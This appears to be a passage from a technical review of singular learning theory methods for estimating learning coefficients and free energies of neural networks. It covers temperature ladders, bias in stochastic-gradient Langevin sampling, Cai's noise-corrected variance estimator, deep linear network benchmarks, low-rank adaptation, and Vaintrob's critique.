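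The extra chains make it possible to estimate the constant term in the free energy. Suppose two solutions each have 100 curved directions, with curvature 1 in the first and 100 in the second, and $h$ is wide enough for all of these directions to count. Both have a learning coefficient of 50, so the estimate at one temperature is the same for both, but their local free energies differ by $\frac12\cdot100\cdot\log100$, or about 230. The extra chains also show whether the $\lambda/\beta$ law holds, which can't be checked at a single temperature.

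The number of temperatures depends on the accuracy we need. For 60,000 observations, the earlier error formulas give these ladder sizes, with equal ratios from $1/n$ to 1:

| $\lambda$ | Stepping-stone | Trapezoidal, error 0.1 | Variance-corrected, error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 670 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 350 | 1,500 | 86 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 4,700 | 150 |

The variance-corrected rule needs accurate variances, though it appears to take little computation because neighbouring distributions don't have to overlap. About 45 trapezoidal intervals are enough to estimate any $\lambda$ to within 1%, since the error and the area are both proportional to $\lambda$.

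Reducing sampling error takes more computation. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and an autocorrelation time of 100, estimating the free energy with a standard error of 1 takes 12 million steps after burn-in, and a standard error of 0.1 takes 1.2 billion. Estimating $\lambda$ with a 1% standard error takes only 1,000 steps, whether we run them all at one temperature or spread them over a ladder. For estimating $\lambda$, the main extra computation the ladder needs is the burn-in at each temperature.

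### What researchers have run on neural networks

No one appears to have published a full ladder for a large neural network. The closest work is *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (2019), which describes thermodynamic integration around one local minimum, using Frenkel and Ladd's 1984 method for physical systems. The path starts from a quadratic approximation to the loss, fitted to posterior samples. The fit treats the weights as independent and sets each weight's curvature to one over its sample variance, so that the starting integral has a known value. The integration then accounts for the difference between the quadratic and the real loss.

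The method assumes that the posterior has one compact peak. If it does, the fitted starting point shortens the path, as in generalised stepping-stone sampling. However, $\lambda$ can't be estimated from the intermediate distributions.

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) kept the problem small enough that they could expect reliable sampling. In their tests of Bayesian prediction, they froze a network's early layers and sampled at most the 18 weights in the last two layers.

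Barajas-Solano sampled all 20,601 weights of a network trained to solve the heat equation, but at only one temperature. (The paper describes two hidden layers of 50 units, which would have 2,751 weights. A count of 20,601 fits three hidden layers of 100.) The No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, ran on a fixed set of 256 points. The estimated learning coefficient was about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random seed.

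Different trained networks could easily give consistent estimates, because the chain measures only how many directions matter for a very rough solution to the equation. The likelihood treats the error in the equation as normal with standard deviation 1, whereas the trained network's typical error is 0.004. An estimate of 9.5 implies that a typical draw has an error of about 0.64, roughly 150 times the trained network's. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the estimates were often negative, which means the chain found lower losses than the supposed minimum, and Barajas-Solano rejected that setting.

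### Errors from stochastic-gradient sampling

Most estimates for larger networks use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step computes the gradient $\hat g$ of the loss on a mini-batch, moves downhill, pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ and adds noise:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\left(n\beta\,\hat g + \frac{w-w^*}{h^2}\right) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is standard normal. The sampler has no accept-or-reject step, because that would require computing the loss on the full data set. The chain therefore settles into a slightly wrong distribution.

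Cai works out the error for $K = u^2$ with exact gradients. Write $a = \eta n\beta$ and ignore the weak pull towards $w^*$. Each step multiplies $u$ by $1-2a$ and adds noise of variance $2\eta$, so the stationary variance $V$ satisfies

$$V = (1-2a)^2V + 2\eta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{1}{2n\beta(1-a)}.$$

The estimates of $\lambda$ from the mean and the variance of the loss then tend to

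$$\frac{1}{2(1-a)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{2(1-a)^2}.$$

With $a = 0.05$ these are 0.526 and 0.554, although $\lambda = 0.5$. More sampling won't help, because the chain is converging to the wrong target.

A 5% bias may be acceptable for tracking changes in $\lambda$, but it is too large for estimating a free energy. If every height on the curve is 5.3% too large, the estimated free energy of a model with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 60,000 observations is too high by 579.

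Reducing the step size causes a different error. Cai ran 100,000 steps on $u^2v^2$ with $n\beta = 10^4$, starting at $(0.2, 0.2)$, where the excess loss times $n\beta$ is 16. The correct mean estimate is 0.430.

| $a$ | Mean estimate | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
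| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

With the smallest step, the chain barely left its starting point. With steps between 0.001 and 0.05, it explored too little of the cross, and with larger steps the discretisation inflated the loss. The average crosses the correct value between 0.05 and 0.1 because the two errors cancel there, so a plausible answer doesn't prove that the step size is right.

This trade-off is harder for neural networks because their curvature varies so much across directions. If $a = 0.05$ in the steepest direction, the starting point affects the samples for about 100,000 steps in a direction with a ten-thousandth of the curvature.

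Gradient noise adds to the spread of the weights. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the variance of one observation's gradient equals the curvature. For $K = u^2$ and mini-batches of $B$ observations, the same calculation then gives a mean estimate of

$$\frac{1 + a\,n\beta/B}{2(1-a)}.$$

With $a = 0.05$, $n\beta = 10{,}000$ and $B = 1{,}024$, the estimate rises from 0.526 to 0.78. Gradient noise adds about ten times as much error here as the finite step does. The effect may be smaller in a network that fits nearly every example, because the individual gradients are close to 0.

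Finally, the losses may be measured on mini-batches. The resulting noise averages out of the expected loss, but not out of a minimum or a variance. In Cai's simulation of $K = u^2$, each recorded loss was the average of 64 evaluations, each with noise of standard deviation 0.002. Using the lowest recorded loss as the baseline gave a learning coefficient estimate of 11.0. The baseline was too low by about 0.001, which became an error of about 10 when multiplied by $n\beta = 10^4$. The variance estimator gave 6.8, of which noise contributed $10^8\times0.002^2/64 = 6.25$.

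### Cai's correction for noisy losses

Cai's shift-invariant variance estimator (SIVE) measures the noise and subtracts it from Imai's variance estimator. At each state $w_m$ that the chain visits after burn-in, SIVE evaluates the loss on $N$ independent mini-batches and records their mean $\bar L_m$ and their sample variance $s_m^2$. The variance of the $\bar L_m$ along the chain contains both real differences in loss and leftover noise of size $s_m^2/N$. The estimate is therefore

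$$\hat\lambda_{\text{SIVE}} = (n\beta)^2\left(\text{sample variance of the }\bar L_m - \text{average of }\frac{s_m^2}{N}\right).$$

For any fixed path, this is an unbiased estimate of $(n\beta)^2$ times the noiseless variance along that path, provided the mini-batches used to measure the loss are independent of those used to move the chain. This holds even if the chain hasn't converged, but since it only concerns the path taken, the method can't correct a chain that samples the wrong distribution. In the simulation of $K = u^2$, SIVE reduced the estimate from 6.8 to 0.58, close to the finite-step target of 0.554.

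Cai then trained five networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and ran five SGLD chains from each saved checkpoint. The averages over the five networks were:

| Epoch | Training loss | Uncorrected variance | SIVE | Usual local estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | 3,084 | 1,385 | −3,161 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 801 | 180 | 253 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 559 | 228 | 373 |

The uncorrected variance fell throughout, while SIVE reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 in every network and then rose by 28% to 39%. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance, enough to hide the rise. Each loss measurement used 512 mini-batches of 64 images, or 32,768 images. A pass through the whole training set would have taken less than twice as much computation and left no noise to subtract. SIVE will be more useful when the data set is far too large for a full pass.

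### Is SIVE measuring a learning coefficient?

Under the $\lambda/\beta$ law with multiplicity 1, the estimates from the mean and the variance should agree. At epoch 100, the mean gives 373 and the variance gives 228, possibly because the data only partly constrain many directions. In the quadratic model above, a direction that contributes $\frac12r$ to the mean, with $r$ between 0 and 1, contributes only $\frac12r^2$ to the variance. Finite steps can't explain the gap, since they inflate the variance more than the mean.

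The readings also depend heavily on $h$. Cai sets $h$ to a multiple of the root mean square weight. At a multiple of 1, a typical draw from the Gaussian is as far from the trained weights as those weights are from zero.

| Multiple | SIVE, epoch 40 | SIVE, epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 70 |
| 1 | 180 | 228 |
| 2 | 463 | 564 |
| 4 | 840 | 894 |

The late rise appears in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and multiple, so it is not specific to one choice of the width $h$. It may still be caused by changes in $h$ during training, because $h$ changes with the size of the weights. At a multiple of 1, the readings grow fast enough with $h$ that a 19% increase in the weights' overall size between epochs 40 and 100 could explain the whole rise. Repeating the runs with the same absolute $h$ at every checkpoint would test this.

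SIVE gives a positive estimate even when the loss has no minimum. If the loss is exactly linear with gradient $g$, the local power posterior is a Gaussian that keeps its width $h$ and shifts downhill by $n\beta h^2g$. The usual local estimate is then $-(n\beta h|g|)^2$, and SIVE is $+(n\beta h|g|)^2$. The estimates have the same signs at epoch 1, where the usual one is −3,161 and SIVE is 1,385. When Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss along each path, the late rise disappeared on average, though it remained in two of the five networks. Cai therefore presents SIVE as a diagnostic at a chosen scale, not as an estimate of $\lambda$ during training.

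### Networks with known local learning coefficients

To test a sampler properly, we need a network whose local learning coefficients we know. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices, one after another, and have no nonlinear units.

Different weights can give the same function but different local learning coefficients. For example, a linear network with two $2\times2$ weight matrices fits the zero function exactly whenever their product is zero. If the first matrix is the identity, the second must be zero, so the loss rises quadratically in four directions and $\lambda = 2$. If both are zero, a small change to just one matrix leaves the loss unchanged, and Aoyagi's formula for linear networks gives $\lambda = 3/2$. The benchmark includes highly degenerate points like the second in networks of up to about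 100 million weights, and more typical points in networks of up to about 10,000. The typical points are limited to smaller networks because computing their exact $\lambda$ requires solving a long series of integer optimisation problems.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers by the error in $\hat\lambda$. At the step sizes where plain SGLD gave the right average, many of its runs diverged. Two variants that adapt the step to each weight, using the RMSProp and Adam rules from neural-network training, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks by $\lambda$ more reliably. However, both overestimated $\lambda$ at typical points, where SGLD was accurate, while SGLD underestimated it at the most degenerate points.

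Failures are also easier to notice with the RMSProp version. When its step size is too large, the estimates become absurd or the run crashes, whereas SGLD can return a wrong number that looks plausible. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw the same difference on attention heads in a small language model, but the exact values there are unknown, so they could only check whether the estimates were consistent.

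There is no proof that these samplers work. The standard guarantees for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers breaks this assumption because it is a polynomial of degree $2N$. The benchmark also covers only one kind of degeneracy. In deep linear networks, $\lambda$ is always half the number of independent directions that leave the optimal set, so the benchmark can't test a case such as $K = w^4$.

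For a deep linear network with ten layers of width 1,000 and a true matrix of rank 250, Aoyagi's formula gives $\lambda\approx373{,}000$, compared with 5 million for half the parameter count. With a million observations, stepping-stone sampling would need about 8,400 temperatures for this network.

### Estimates for low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a network by adding a product of two thin matrices to one of its weight matrices. The known learning coefficient for such a product is derived by assuming that every low-rank change is detectable from the data. Ferry and colleagues show that the surrounding network determines which changes affect the output, so the true $\lambda$ can be lower.

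Their sampler is a Langevin method with an accept-or-reject step, which removes the finite-step bias. They start it at the fitted weights and use a Gaussian prior of width 1. In one experiment, they adapted a linearised version of RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, to score the similarity of sentence pairs. The two thin matrices had 12,288 weights in total. The standard formula gives $\lambda = 6{,}112$, but all the estimates were below 256.

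The experiment used 512 sentence pairs with one score each, so the data can constrain at most 512 directions to leading order, which limits the estimate to half that number, 256. The formula's $\lambda$ of 6,112 assumes unlimited data and that every low-rank change is visible. The experiment had fewer observations than that $\lambda$, so an estimate far below it doesn't mean that the sampler failed.

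The estimates also varied greatly between layers. In a smaller network adapted to rotated digits, they fell from the first hidden layer to the fourth, and all were far below the formula's values. Most agreed with a Gaussian approximation at the same temperature, so in those layers a singular expansion adds little beyond counting the curved directions.

Ferry and colleagues warn that the estimate can vary with temperature, particularly in deep models. For 512 observations, the twelve-temperature ladder they use for their quadratic fit runs from $\beta = 0.016$ to $1.6$. This range includes the ordinary posterior at $\beta = 1$ but not the Gaussian at $\beta = 0$. Adding a few temperatures near $\beta = 0$ would complete the local ladder, but twelve to twenty temperatures would give only a rough estimate of the free energy.

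### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that measured quantities such as $\hat\lambda$ are real and useful but need not come from an expansion around a singularity. SLT is singular learning theory, the theory behind the free-energy expansion. The expansion holds for a fixed network as the amount of data goes to infinity. The amount needed could, in the worst case, be exponential in the number of weights, which is very large in real networks.

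The expansion also holds only if the singularity is exact. Almost any small change to the loss removes the singularity, except for degeneracies enforced by the network's symmetries, and the limiting $\lambda$ then returns to nearly its value for a regular model.

Both points are easy to see in small models. For the second, take $K = w^4 + 0.001w^2$. The limiting value is $\lambda = 1/2$, but the quadratic term is invisible until $n\beta$ is around a million:

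| $n\beta$ | $\beta$ × mean excess loss |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.49 |

The earlier quadratic loss illustrates the first if its curvatures fall as $c_i = 1/i^2$ over a very large number of directions. At $h = 1$, $\beta$ times the mean excess loss is then about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{n\beta}$, so the free energy grows like $\sqrt n$ instead of $\log n$. With 10,000 directions the model is regular and $\lambda = 5{,}000$, but we would need far more than 100 million observations to see that value.

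Vaintrob gives two examples closer to practice. The first is a network that learns modular addition. A mean-field theory, which treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a common distribution, predicts the network's free energy. The leading coefficient is an integral over that distribution and need not be rational, whereas a learning coefficient must be. The second is a product of two matrices that approximates a target whose singular values fall as a power law. The singular expansion treats the small singular values as exactly 0 and requires a clear gap between them and the larger ones. Vaintrob reports that the expansion fails to predict the free energy even to leading order for any choice of cutoff and sample size, but leaves out most of the calculation.

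The objection does not apply to thermodynamic integration itself, because the identity requires no assumption about singularities or sample size. In the power-law example, the area under the curve is still the exact free energy. Vaintrob accepts this and suggests calling the measured quantities by their physical names, such as free energy and heat capacity.

The learning coefficient can still be informative over a range of scales when a singularity is only approximate. For example, the loss $w^4 + 0.001w^2$ has no exact quartic minimum, but at any realistic sample size it behaves as if it did, and 1/4 describes its complexity better than the limiting 1/2. If $\beta$ times the excess loss stays nearly constant over several factors of ten in $\beta$ and at several widths $h$, we can treat it as an effective learning coefficient for that range. Cai's MNIST readings fail this test, since they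 change thirteenfold at epoch 40 as the width grows eightfold. The deep linear networks can't show whether approximate singularities are informative, because their singularities are exact by construction.
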